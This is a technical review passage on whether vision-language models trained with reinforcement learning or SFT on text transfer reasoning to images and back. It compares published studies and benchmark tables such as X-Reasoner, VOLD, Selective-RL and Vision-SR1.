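The training data may also explain why SFT generalizes worse. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples to close the gap. Chu and colleagues had instead trained on card-game attempts that included mistakes and the verifier's feedback, but accuracy under the changed rules still fell. They blamed SFT itself, but they ran this experiment only on the text version, and using more varied examples doesn't test whether better chosen ones would help.

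Some SFT was still necessary. When the team skipped it and applied reinforcement learning directly to the text card game, every run failed because the model's output was rambling and the verifier couldn't find an answer to score.

### Why the image version can gain less

A picture usually makes a task harder to read as well as putting it in a different form. In a simplified model, let v be the chance that the model reads the image correctly and s the chance that it solves the problem once it has the facts. Ignoring lucky errors,

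accuracy on text ≈ s

accuracy on images ≈ v × s

Suppose v is 0.5, and training raises s from 0.4 to 0.6 in both versions. Accuracy then rises from 40% to 60% on text but from 20% to 30% on images. The image version shows half the gain, even though the reward improved reasoning by the same amount in both.

Misreading images also makes training less efficient, because more groups of rollouts fail completely and give GRPO no learning signal. With eight rollouts per group, the chance of this at the start of training is 0.6⁸, or about 2%, for text. For images it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, if misreadings are independent across rollouts. If the model instead misreads the same half of the images every time, about half the groups provide no signal.

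A smaller gain on images is weak evidence that a reward suits images less well, because the model may instead be misreading the images. To separate the two explanations, researchers need either an independent measure of how well the model reads the images, like the recognition scores in the card game, or an experiment that makes the images easier to read without changing the reward.

### Text-trained models on the same questions as images

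*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses paired questions from two synthetic tasks to test whether a model trained on the text version can answer the image version. In the shape-area task, the model adds up the areas of several shapes. In the grid-position task, it finds the shape closest to a target on a grid, counting steps along rows and columns. The text version states each shape's color and its dimensions or position. The image version shows the shapes, with labeled dimensions for the area task.

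The team trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 4,000 text examples of each task, then tested them on 500 questions per task in each form. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and rewards for correctness and format. SFT used worked solutions to the same questions.

After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on grid positions in text but 4.2% on the same kind of question drawn as an image. Reinforcement learning did a little better, reaching 5.2% on grid positions in images. On the image version of the shape-area task, it raised the model's accuracy from 20.8% to 28.0%, still far below the text result. The 20.8% is probably the untrained model's score, since the model trained with SFT on text scored 16.2%.

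Li and colleagues also trained on the image versions directly, which helps locate the problem. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on image questions, in percent.

| Training | Shape area | Grid position |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on text | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| RL on text | 28.0 | 5.2 |
| RL on images | 74.6 | 83.2 |

The same kind of reward worked well once the training questions contained images, so the method carried over, though the skill that the model had practiced in text mostly did not. A loss of necessary details in the encoder can't explain the low scores after text training, because the same architecture could learn the task from images.

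Training on text before images did help with reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.6% on grid positions when trained on images alone and 64.4% when trained on text first. The second model had more training in total, which may explain some of the gain. With SFT, training on text first made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that worked solutions already show the model how to reason, while a model trained on final answers has to discover a method and benefits from having found one in text.

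### Combining two skills

The same study also tests method transfer more directly. Li and colleagues trained models on the two tasks separately, once in text and once in images, then asked them for the combined area of the target shape and the shape nearest to it, which requires both skills. Each model got this question in the form it had trained on. The scores are percentages.

| Training | 3B, text | 7B, text | 3B, images | 7B, images |
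|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| SFT on the separate skills | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| RL on the separate skills | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

Reinforcement learning beats SFT in both forms, as in Chu and colleagues' experiments, but here the gain is much smaller with images. Errors on the separate skills explain only part of the shortfall. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6% on one skill and 83.2% on the other. If success on the two were independent, it should have scored about 62% on the combination, but it scored 31.2%.

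Difficulty reading the images may explain some of the rest. The combined images put dimension labels and a grid in one picture, and can be up to 1,000 pixels across, compared with 512 for the separate tasks. The model had trained on each kind of picture but never on both in one image. In text, combining the tasks only makes the description longer.

The remedy that Li and colleagues tried supports the same conclusion. They made the model describe the image before reasoning and rewarded correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape. Together, the two changes raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the combined question from 31.2% to 52.8%. The intermediate rewards alone raised it to 39.6%, while the description alone lowered it to 28.0%. On the simpler area task, though, the description alone scored highest, at 87.4%.

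### Adding a caption

If reading the image is the obstacle, describing it in words should speed up learning even when nothing else changes. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a collection of 179 visual puzzles and games with automatic verifiers. (Meng and Du were also the lead authors on *MM-Eureka*.) The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four of these environments, using the same puzzles and rewards but giving it either the image alone or the image with a caption describing the state shown.

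In two of the environments, the model gives a single answer. In one it finds the largest connected block of land on a grid map, and in the other the longest path through a network with weighted links. The remaining two are games played over many turns, Minesweeper and FrozenLake. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

Captions improved learning in all four. The difference was greatest for the longest path, where the model made little progress from images alone but quickly approached the maximum reward with captions. In the two games, the model learned faster with captions and finished with better results. The evidence is a set of training curves with no table of scores, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its exact size.

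This result adds to the earlier comparisons because it shows that the reward could train the model to solve the longest-path puzzle. When the model had only the image, it rarely produced an answer that the reward could reinforce. Meng and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, which may have made this problem harder to overcome. In the card game, where reading did improve, the encoder was trainable.

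A caption saves the model from having to read the image, but it also selects the parts of the picture that matter and puts them in a convenient order. In another Gym-V experiment, removing the written rules from the prompt largely prevented learning in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, even though the picture stayed the same. Text can evidently help for reasons other than the model's trouble reading images. The curves also measure reward with the caption present, so they don't show that the model became better at reading images, and it may have learned to ignore the image altogether.

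### Diagrams and equivalent descriptions

Geometry allows a stricter pairing, because a program can generate both the picture and the text from the same formal list of facts. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi et al., 2025) uses this method to build MathLens, a test of 926 geometry problems. Each problem has a diagram and a plain description, with sentences such as "Segment AB is equal in length to segment CD". The question leaves out any fact that the diagram supplies, so the model needs either the diagram or the description to solve the problem.

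MathLens also separately measures how well a model reads the diagram. Each problem comes with about seven two-choice questions about single facts in the diagram, which together cover everything the formal solution needs. Chung and colleagues use the results to classify wrong answers. If the model fails these questions but solves the text version, the likely fault is perception. If it passes them but fails the text version, the fault is reasoning. If it passes both but still fails the original problem, they put the failure in a separate category.

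They trained no models, but compared published models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with the models their developers had started from. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning on images improved modestly on both diagrams and descriptions. Where developers had first used SFT on difficult text problems, the SFT mainly improved performance on descriptions, and the reinforcement learning that followed improved performance on both, but more on diagrams. So a reward computed from the final answer can improve reading, at least when the model already reasons well. All the models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the questions about single facts.

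But the gains from reinforcement learning alone are small. On diagrams, the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved 33.2% of the problems. VL-Rethinker, one of the models trained directly with reinforcement learning, solved 35.7%. MM-Eureka solved 31.3%, fewer than the starting model, even though it had gained almost five points on MathVista. With 926 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence. Still, they suggest that gains on a popular benchmark can shrink on newly drawn figures.

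Reinforcement learning mostly reduced the number of problems where the model failed both the reading questions and the text version. On many of those problems, the model could answer the reading questions and solve the text version after training but still got the diagram version wrong.

Chung and colleagues interpret this as a failure to coordinate reading with reasoning, but the reading questions may instead be too easy. A question about which of two angles measures 50 degrees specifies what to look for, while the full problem requires the model to work out which facts to extract. A model could answer every reading question correctly and still overlook a marked angle in the full problem, so the category may contain some perception errors.

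Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the published models differ in their data and settings as well as in the type of training, which weakens the comparison between training methods. The pairs isolate the effect of the question's form very well, but they can't show what causes a difference between two models.

### How training can widen the gap

A model may do worse on images partly because of the questions it was trained on. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, tested this with geometry problems from PGPS9K, a dataset whose figures mark every necessary length, angle and relation. In the full-text form, the prompt repeats these facts in words. It might state that two sides are perpendicular, one side is 24 and an angle is 30 degrees, then ask for the length y. In the short form, the prompt only asks the model to find y from the image.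 Both forms include the same figure, so the test compares prompts with and without redundant text.

The team trained Qwen2.5-VL models on one form or the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested them on both. Answers counted as correct if they were within 1% of the reference. Scores and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Training prompts | Full-text test | Short-form test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
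| 3B | None | 24.0 | 18.1 | 5.9 |
| 3B | Full text | 62.1 | 44.8 | 17.3 |
| 3B | Short form | 51.2 | 50.5 | 0.7 |
| 7B | None | 37.8 | 30.0 | 7.8 |
| 7B | Full text | 74.2 | 53.8 | 20.5 |
| 7B | Short form | 63.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |

Training on full text widened the gap in both models, and training on the short form nearly closed it. Full-text training did not make either model worse at using figures. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's short-form score by almost 24 points, but it raised the full-text score by more than 36.

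When the prompt includes the full text, a rollout can earn full reward either by reading the figure or by copying the facts from the prompt, which is easier. The verifier can't distinguish between the two. With the short form, a rollout has to get the facts from the figure, so the same reward favors accurate reading. Developers who reuse image datasets with wordy prompts may therefore train text reasoning more than they intend to, even if the reward has no flaw.

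Training on the short form gave a lower full-text score, so Yao and colleagues tried combining the two kinds of prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing them gave 70.1% on full text and 65.7% on the short form. Training on full text first and the short form second gave 70.6% and 66.3%. They recommend this sequence, but for the smaller model mixing was better on both tests, by about two and three points respectively.

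They also added a training term that uses the pair directly. The model first solves a problem with the full text. If the answer is correct, the term pushes the model's word-by-word predictions without the text toward those it made with the text. Using this term, followed by short-form training, gave the 7-billion-parameter model 73.4% and 67.9%, the best combination in the study.

These gains depended on the style of the figures. After full-text training, the first stage of the sequence, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on MathVerse, another geometry test, than it had before training. Its score fell from 55.0% to 50.0% on questions with more text, and from 45.8% to 44.4% on those that rely more on the figure. Adding the short-form stage raised the scores to 57.0% and 50.6%. Yao and colleagues point out that PGPS9K marks parallel lines and equal angles on the figure, while MathVerse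 often leaves the model to infer them. A model trained on PGPS9K can therefore learn to read the marks without learning to infer these properties when they are unmarked.

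## Training on text and testing on images

Training VLMs on text alone has had mixed results on images. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model learned the grid-position task almost perfectly in text, but then answered only about 4% of the questions correctly in image form. Several teams, however, have raised VLMs' scores on well-known image benchmarks with text-only training.

### The case for text

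In a VLM, the encoder and projector supply visual tokens, and the language model reasons over them with the same parameters it uses for text. If reasoning does not depend on the type of input, a model that learns from text to plan and check a derivation should also do so when the facts come from a figure. *X-REASONER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this hypothesis.

Training on text also has a practical advantage, since there are large collections of mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program can check. Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025) note in *VOLD* that most image datasets instead pose simple perception tasks, such as naming the objects on a sofa.

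In the simple model from the previous section, accuracy on images is roughly v × s, where v is the chance of reading the image correctly and s is the chance of solving the problem once the language model has the facts. Text training can raise s, but it cannot directly raise v, because no image passes through the encoder. If v is 0.8 and s rises from 0.4 to 0.5, accuracy on images rises from 32% to 40%. If v is close to zero, as it may have been for the grid drawings, raising s barely changes accuracy. If text training raises s by the same amount but lowers v from 0.8 to 0.7, accuracy still rises from 32% to 35%, so a higher benchmark total can hide worse image reading.

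*LMM-R1* (2025) provided early support for the hypothesis. In a 3-billion-parameter model, text-only reinforcement learning significantly improved reasoning about images, while the same kind of training directly on image problems brought limited gains.

### X-Reasoner and its image-trained rivals

Liu and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 114,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and science questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, which are long and full of self-checking. This kind of SFT can cause a model to keep reasoning without ever finishing. In a similar run on medical questions, this happened in about 17% of the model's answers, and forcing it to finish at a set length raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 61.9%.

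The team then ran GRPO on about 57,000 text-only mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a reward only for correct answers. The resulting model, X-Reasoner, was not trained on images in either stage. The table compares it with the starting model and with published models trained on images. Scores are percentages, and a dash means the comparison gives no score.

| Model | Added training | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
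|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 53.0 | 38.7 | 62.8 | 25.0 |
| MAmmoTH-VL2-7B | Images | 54.7 | 40.7 | 68.1 | – |
| Mulberry-7B | Images | 55.0 | 36.8 | 63.1 | – |
| R1-Onevision-7B | Images | – | – | 64.1 | 29.9 |
| MM-Eureka-8B | Images | 49.2 | – | 67.1 | 22.2 |
| X-Reasoner | Text | 56.4 | 43.0 | 69.0 | 29.6 |

X-Reasoner leads on three of the four tests and nearly ties for the lead on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures. Liu and colleagues conclude that text training probably provides most of the learning needed for multimodal reasoning. The table isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the models it compares had different starting points, data and training methods.

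The MathVista gain is particularly doubtful. In *Open Vision Reasoner*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the same Qwen model without the additional training and got 69.2, slightly more than X-Reasoner's score. They also list two image-trained models from the same Qwen family, VL-Rethinker at 73.7 and a Qwen version of MM-Eureka at 72.6. On MathVision, the two teams' baseline scores are close (25.0 and 25.5), and X-Reasoner scores slightly higher than VL-Rethinker (28.4) and MM-Eureka (28.1). So text training appears to keep up with image training on hard mathematics, but may fall behind on MathVista, where many questions concern charts and photographs.

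The subject of the training text also affects how much scores on image tests improve. When Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without SFT, training on mathematics text raised the MathVision score from 24.7 to 28.1, while training on medical text raised it to 26.2. Medical text helped more on OmniMedVQA, a test with medical images, where it raised the score from 57.4 to 59.2, compared with 58.4 for mathematics text. So even if reasoning carries over from text to images, it carries over better within the same subject.

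### Removing questions that need no image

Some benchmark questions can be answered from the text alone, so a model can improve on them without using the image. To control for this, Liu and colleagues hid the images and sampled three answers per question from both the starting model and X-Reasoner. They removed the questions that the models consistently solved without the images, then compared scores on the rest.

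| Test | Questions kept | Before | X-Reasoner | Gain | Gain on full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 592 of 900 | 39.3 | 41.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,471 of 1,730 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| MathVista | 743 of 1,000 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| MathVision | 2,592 of 3,040 | 18.6 | 21.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The gains on the remaining questions are smaller, but they are still good evidence that text training improves answers that depend on the image. X-Reasoner answered 62 more MathVista questions correctly than the starting model, and only about 20 of that net gain came from the remaining questions.

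The filter removed questions that X-Reasoner itself could solve without the image, which puts X-Reasoner at a disadvantage in the comparison. But it kept questions that a model solved in two of three attempts without the image, so some of the remaining gain may come from guessing or clues in the wording.

### Adding a text-only teacher

A small model often fails every rollout for a hard problem, and GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. VOLD adds a teacher that comments on each token. The student is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the teacher is Qwen3-8B, a language model that cannot take images. The student writes a rollout for a mathematics problem in text. The teacher reads it and, at each position, supplies its own probability for the token that the student chose. The training loss is

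loss = GRPO loss + β × (1 − r) × D

where r is the rollout's reward, D measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's over the whole rollout, and β sets the weight of the teacher. Training averages the second term over rollouts. A correct rollout has r = 1, which switches the teacher off and lets the student keep a method that worked. The teacher still provides a signal when every rollout in a group fails. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because the student learns from text that it wrote itself.

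The teacher helps only if the student's rollouts resemble text the teacher might have written. Otherwise, the teacher's next-token predictions carry little information. Bousselham and colleagues therefore began with SFT on solutions written by the teacher. To test whether this step matters, they compared it with SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and LogicVista tests visual logic.

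| Test | Untrained | SFT solutions from | After SFT | SFT and RL | SFT, RL and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 27.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 27.1 | Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 29.7 | 32.0 |
| MathVision | 21.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| MathVision | 21.9 | Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| LogicVista | 40.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| LogicVista | 40.3 | Qwen3-8B | 28.9 | 38.3 | 45.0 |

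The teacher added almost nothing after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but after SFT on the teacher's own solutions it added 4.0 points on MathVision and 6.7 on LogicVista, even though that SFT had first made the student worse. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the initial drop to wrong solutions, which they had not filtered out. The alignment also took many steps of SFT. The teacher brought no benefit after 500 steps, and the benefit leveled off only after about 3,000. A teacher with 14 billion parameters was no better overall than the one with 8 billion.

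VOLD also outperformed two image-trained models built from the same 3-billion-parameter VLM on most tests. On MathVerse it scored 37.9, compared with 36.4 for VLAA-Thinker, although about 40% of VLAA-Thinker's training images overlapped with evaluation sets. Further reinforcement learning on VLAA-Thinker's image data raised VOLD's MathVerse score to 38.7 and its MathVista score from 61.9 to 63.4. These gains are small, and they may come as much from the extra training as from the images, because there was no control that received more text training instead.

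### What text training does to perception

Wei and colleagues used much more text training. They fine-tuned the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 2 million text examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then ran PPO on about 300,000 text and image problems with an exact-match reward. The final model, an average of several checkpoints, scored 51.8% on MathVision, up from 25.5% for the original model. On the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, the score rose from 41.1% to 54.6%. Since the reinforcement learning included images, these gains can't be attributed to text training alone.

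Their perception tests do separate the two stages. POPE has questions about whether a named object is in a picture, RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes, and BLINK and MME cover a range of visual skills.

| Test | Untrained | After text SFT | After mixed RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 53.7 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| POPE | 86.1 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.3 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| MME (points) | 1,659.7 | 1,549.8 | 1,559.1 |
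| HallusionBench | 49.0 | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Reinforcement learning recovered the loss on BLINK, but only 2.4 of the 6.2 points lost on RealWorldQA and less than a tenth of the loss on MME. Wei and colleagues' description of this later stage as recovering the lost perception therefore fits BLINK better than the other two benchmarks. Scores on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and invented details, improved during the text stage, however, perhaps because its questions reward careful reasoning enough to outweigh some misreading of the images.

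VOLD reports the same pattern in the perception and reasoning parts of MMStar, a general image benchmark. The overall score barely changed, from 55.9 to 55.2, but perception fell from 58.4 to 54.4 while reasoning rose from 53.5 to 55.9. For VLAA-Thinker, the image-trained model, perception fell further, to 53.2, and reasoning rose further, to 58.6. Bousselham and colleagues infer that the trade-off comes from training for reasoning in general. One comparison model can't establish that, but it does show that adding images to the training data isn't enough to protect perception.

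The reward is one possible explanation. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) finds that rewards for the final answer track reasoning more closely than perception, so they give perception only a weak signal. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team follows text-only distillation with reinforcement learning on text and image tasks.

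Wei and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for habits in the model's reasoning that might carry over. From the beginning of the text stage, the model often wrote phrases such as "let me see the image again". DeepSeek-R1's solutions contain similar phrases, although that model had no image to look at, so the wording alone is weak evidence that the VLM looks again. The measured rate at which backtracking in text transferred to revisiting the image rose from 2.5% to 17.3% over training. The rate for checking a conclusion against the image stayed near zero. This fits poorly with the claim that reasoning is independent of input, since checking against a picture is a part of reasoning that a model can't practice on text.

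### Transferring the parameter change

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) present the most recent approach, Selective-RL, in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*. They train a text model with reinforcement learning and copy part of the resulting parameter change into a VLM, without training the VLM itself.

Let V be the parameters of the VLM's language model, B those of a text model of the same family before reinforcement learning, and R those of the text model afterward. The difference between the trained text model and the VLM splits into two parts:

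R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

R − B is the change made by reinforcement learning, while B − V existed before it. Standard merging moves the VLM a small fraction of the way toward R, so it adds a fraction of both differences. Ji and colleagues isolate R − B and then discard most of its structure.

The change consists of one matrix for each of the model's attention and feed-forward weight matrices. Singular value decomposition writes each change matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size. Selective-RL keeps only the largest pattern and scales it up to the size of the original change matrix. For example, suppose a two-by-two change matrix has 4 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its overall size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the method drops the 3 and raises the 4 to 5. In the Qwen model, the largest pattern typically holds only 18% of the squared size of the change, so the method discards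 most of the change.

The merged parameters are

V + 0.05 × (B − V) + 0.05 × (scaled largest pattern of R − B)

The baseline has the same form but uses all of R − B. The text models were trained on mathematics problems, and the vision encoders were left unchanged. Ji and colleagues tested three VLMs on five benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| VLM | Test | Untouched | Whole change | Selective-RL |
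|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 75.00 | 76.70 | 81.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVision | 37.50 | 40.46 | 49.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 54.80 | 55.93 | 59.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | MathVision | 13.82 | 15.13 | 18.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | MMStar | 43.80 | 44.33 | 44.13 |
| Idefics2-8B | MathVision | 17.11 | 17.76 | 17.43 |
| Idefics2-8B | MMStar | 49.53 | 49.47 | 49.40 |

Selective-RL outperformed the whole change in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Its largest advantage was 8.55 points, on MathVision with Qwen3-VL, where it gained 11.51 points over the untouched VLM. MathVision has only 304 questions here, so an advantage of 8.55 points means 26 more correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.8 to 13.3 points. The advantage was much smaller on Idefics2, where Selective-RL lost slightly on two of the five tests.

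The direction of the change matters. Ten random patterns of the same size averaged 74.05 on MathVista, below the untouched model's 75.00. Merging in only the older differences, B − V, gave 74.70. Ji and colleagues don't establish why the largest pattern transfers so well. The smaller ones may hold adjustments that suit only the text model in which they arose.

This small change had little effect on perception in Qwen3-VL, whereas the long text SFT in Open Vision Reasoner harmed it. OCRBench, a test of reading text, went from 78.6 to 78.7 and POPE from 86.9 to 86.8, although TextVQA, on text in photographs, rose by 1.6 points. Across these studies, the reliable gains are in mathematics and multi-step academic questions, while recognizing objects and reading fine detail stay about the same or get worse. There is less evidence on locating objects, because none of these benchmarks requires the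 model to draw a box around an object.

### How much the reward contributes

Most of these recipes combine SFT with reinforcement learning, so a gain after text training may not come from the reward. Liu and colleagues tested the stages separately at 7 billion parameters. Bousselham and colleagues did the same in a 3-billion-parameter replication of X-Reasoner, using a similar set of SFT examples. The NEJM column gives scores on a quiz on medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 7-billion-parameter scores come from a separate comparison and differ slightly from those above.

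| Training on text | 7B, MMMU-Pro | 7B, NEJM | 3B, MMMU-Pro | 3B, MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 41.8 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
| SFT | 40.4 | 45.0 | 27.3 | 22.0 |
| RL | 40.6 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 23.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 42.5 | 45.7 | 31.0 | 24.4 |

For the larger model on MMMU-Pro, each stage contributed about half of the gain. On the medical quiz, SFT alone produced most of the gain. For the smaller model on MMMU-Pro, neither stage alone raised the score much, but together they added 3.9 points. A single percentage for the reward's share of the gain would therefore be misleading.

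Liu and colleagues think SFT supplies the long reasoning that reinforcement learning then refines. The average answer grew from 122 words to 946 after SFT, but only to 232 after reinforcement learning alone. Part of the refinement may just be that fewer answers ran past the length limit during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took about 1,800 GPU-hours and SFT only 64, although the SFT figure doesn't include generating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

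In their merging experiments, Ji and colleagues also transferred changes from text models trained with SFT, which uses no reward. Transferring the whole change gave a MathVista score of 77.1 for SFT and 76.7 for reinforcement learning. Transferring only the largest pattern in the change gave 78.0 for SFT and 81.0 for reinforcement learning. Skills learned by imitation can therefore transfer to images too, though in this experiment reinforcement learning gave the better result when only the largest pattern was transferred. X-Reasoner and Open Vision Reasoner don't fully separate imitation from reinforcement learning, because the solutions their models imitated came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning on text.

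## Effects of image training on text skills

Because a VLM uses the same language-model parameters with and without an image, rewards on image tasks also affect text skills such as algebra, general knowledge and conversation. Multi-step image problems could improve these skills because they exercise the planning and checking that text problems need. But many image tasks have answers of only a few words, and a model trained on them may skip steps in a long derivation. Researchers had already seen language reasoning decline, especially in mathematics, in VLMs trained by imitation on image instructions, and called this text-only forgetting.

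### Vision-SR1's two rewards

*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Vision-SR1, a training method that divides each response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. The description should contain everything in the image that is needed to answer the question.

The model then answers twice. In the first pass it receives the image and the question, writes all three parts, and earns an answer reward if the answer is correct. In the second pass it receives only the question and its own description. If it still reaches the correct answer, the original response earns a perception reward as well. The total is

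r = r_visual + r_answer + α × r_format

where r_visual and r_answer are 1 or 0 and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the format reward. Some other perception rewards need labels from people or a stronger model, but here the policy grades its own description.

The table applies this to the four rollouts from the shop's bar chart, where the correct answer is 30. It assumes that all four follow the format and that the second pass always subtracts correctly. Each advantage is a rollout's reward minus the group mean, because Li, Yu and colleagues' version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

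| Rollout | Description | First answer | Second answer | Advantage, answer reward only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 70 | 30 | 30 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| B | 40 and 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| C | 40 and 70 | 110 | 30 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| D | 45 and 75 | 30 | 30 | +0.5 | +0.75 |

The perception reward separates the misreading in B from the bad arithmetic in C, but it doesn't catch D, whose two misreadings cancel out in both passes. Because it measures whether a description leads to the right answer, a false description can earn the reward, and so would one that simply stated the answer.

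The team trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, first with SFT on about 9,000 examples and then with one pass of GRPO over about 47,000 image questions. Roughly 30% of these questions were mathematics, 30% science, and 40% charts and general scenes. For comparison, the team retrained Vision-R1, an earlier recipe that rewards only the answer and the format, on the same image questions.

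On eight image tests, Vision-SR1 averaged 58.8 at the larger model size and 52.9 at the smaller, compared with 57.4 and 50.6 for Vision-R1. Removing the perception reward but keeping the three-part layout lowered Vision-SR1's averages to 57.7 at the larger size and 51.5 at the smaller, so the reward added a little over one point.

It's less clear that the reward made the models examine the images more closely. Li, Yu and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly even though its description was insufficient. For the larger model, nearly all of the improvement came from one test, MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5% to 4.7%. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.6% in the published summary, but the eight individual rates average about the same with and without the reward.

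### Text scores after image training

The same study then tested the models on text-only benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover many academic subjects, GSM8K has school word problems, and MATH-500 has 500 harder math problems. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before RL | 34.3 | 15.1 | 78.5 | 65.2 |
| 3B | Vision-R1 | 47.7 | 23.1 | 82.2 | 66.0 |
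| 3B | Vision-SR1 | 48.1 | 23.2 | 83.2 | 68.6 |
| 7B | Before RL | 33.4 | 17.1 | 86.0 | 73.4 |
| 7B | Vision-R1 | 53.4 | 26.7 | 85.5 | 68.2 |
| 7B | Vision-SR1 | 56.1 | 26.3 | 87.6 | 70.8 |

In tests by Li, Yu and colleagues, scores fell after image training only in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model improved on every test. On MATH-500, the larger model lost 5.2 points with Vision-R1 and 2.6 with Vision-SR1. On GSM8K, it lost half a point with Vision-R1 and gained 1.6 with Vision-SR1. These scores support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that image training degrades text mathematics and that their split reward limits the damage.

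A score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Vision-R1's loss of 5.2 points, or 26 problems, may well be real, but the 13-problem difference between the two recipes could be due to chance. The recipes also differ in both response layout and reward. Text results for the version without the perception reward would separate the effects of layout and reward, but the team tested that version only on images.

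The larger model's low starting scores are another reason to doubt the large gains in general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 3-billion-parameter one on MMLU-Pro, which is odd for two models of the same family. On MMMU, Li, Yu and colleagues report 33.5 for the larger model before this training, while the X-Reasoner paper reports 53.0. Perhaps the model often gave correct answers in a form that the checker couldn't use. Training would then raise the score by teaching the format, without adding knowledge.

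### Long Grounded Thoughts

In *Long Grounded Thoughts*, Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that training on images improved text reasoning. Their dataset has more than a million multiple-choice questions about photographs. A language model wrote the questions from detailed captions and object coordinates, then merged some of them into harder, multi-step questions. A VLM drafted a short solution to each question, and a text-only reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, which was also given the caption, extended the draft.

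The team trained the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these solutions with SFT. Starting from the resulting model, they separately tried GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). For GRPO, a judge gave 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the format. DPO learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses and samples no new ones. The table gives scores on MMLU-Pro and, for comparison, on two of the image tests, V\* Bench (searching detailed photographs) and CV-Bench (spatial reasoning).

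| Training | MMLU-Pro | V\* Bench | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.15 | 75.39 | 74.52 |
| SFT | 50.82 | 79.05 | 80.60 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.00 | 81.68 | 83.80 |
| SFT, then DPO | 47.07 | 80.10 | 81.51 |

The reported 3.7-point gain on text comes entirely from SFT. GRPO raised both image scores further but returned the text score to its level before SFT. This is better evidence about reinforcement learning than the Vision-SR1 comparison because it includes a text score from just before GRPO began. It suggests that training with the image reward lowered the text score by almost four points.

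The SFT gain is also weaker evidence about the effect of images than it seems. The models that extended the solutions were strong text reasoners, so the VLM was imitating the kind of long written reasoning that text-only SFT supplies. The quality of those solutions evidently matters. VLAA-Thinker, the image-trained model VOLD used for comparison, scored only 21.56 on MMLU-Pro, while Virgo, a VLM trained on about 19,000 mostly mathematical examples, scored 37.95.

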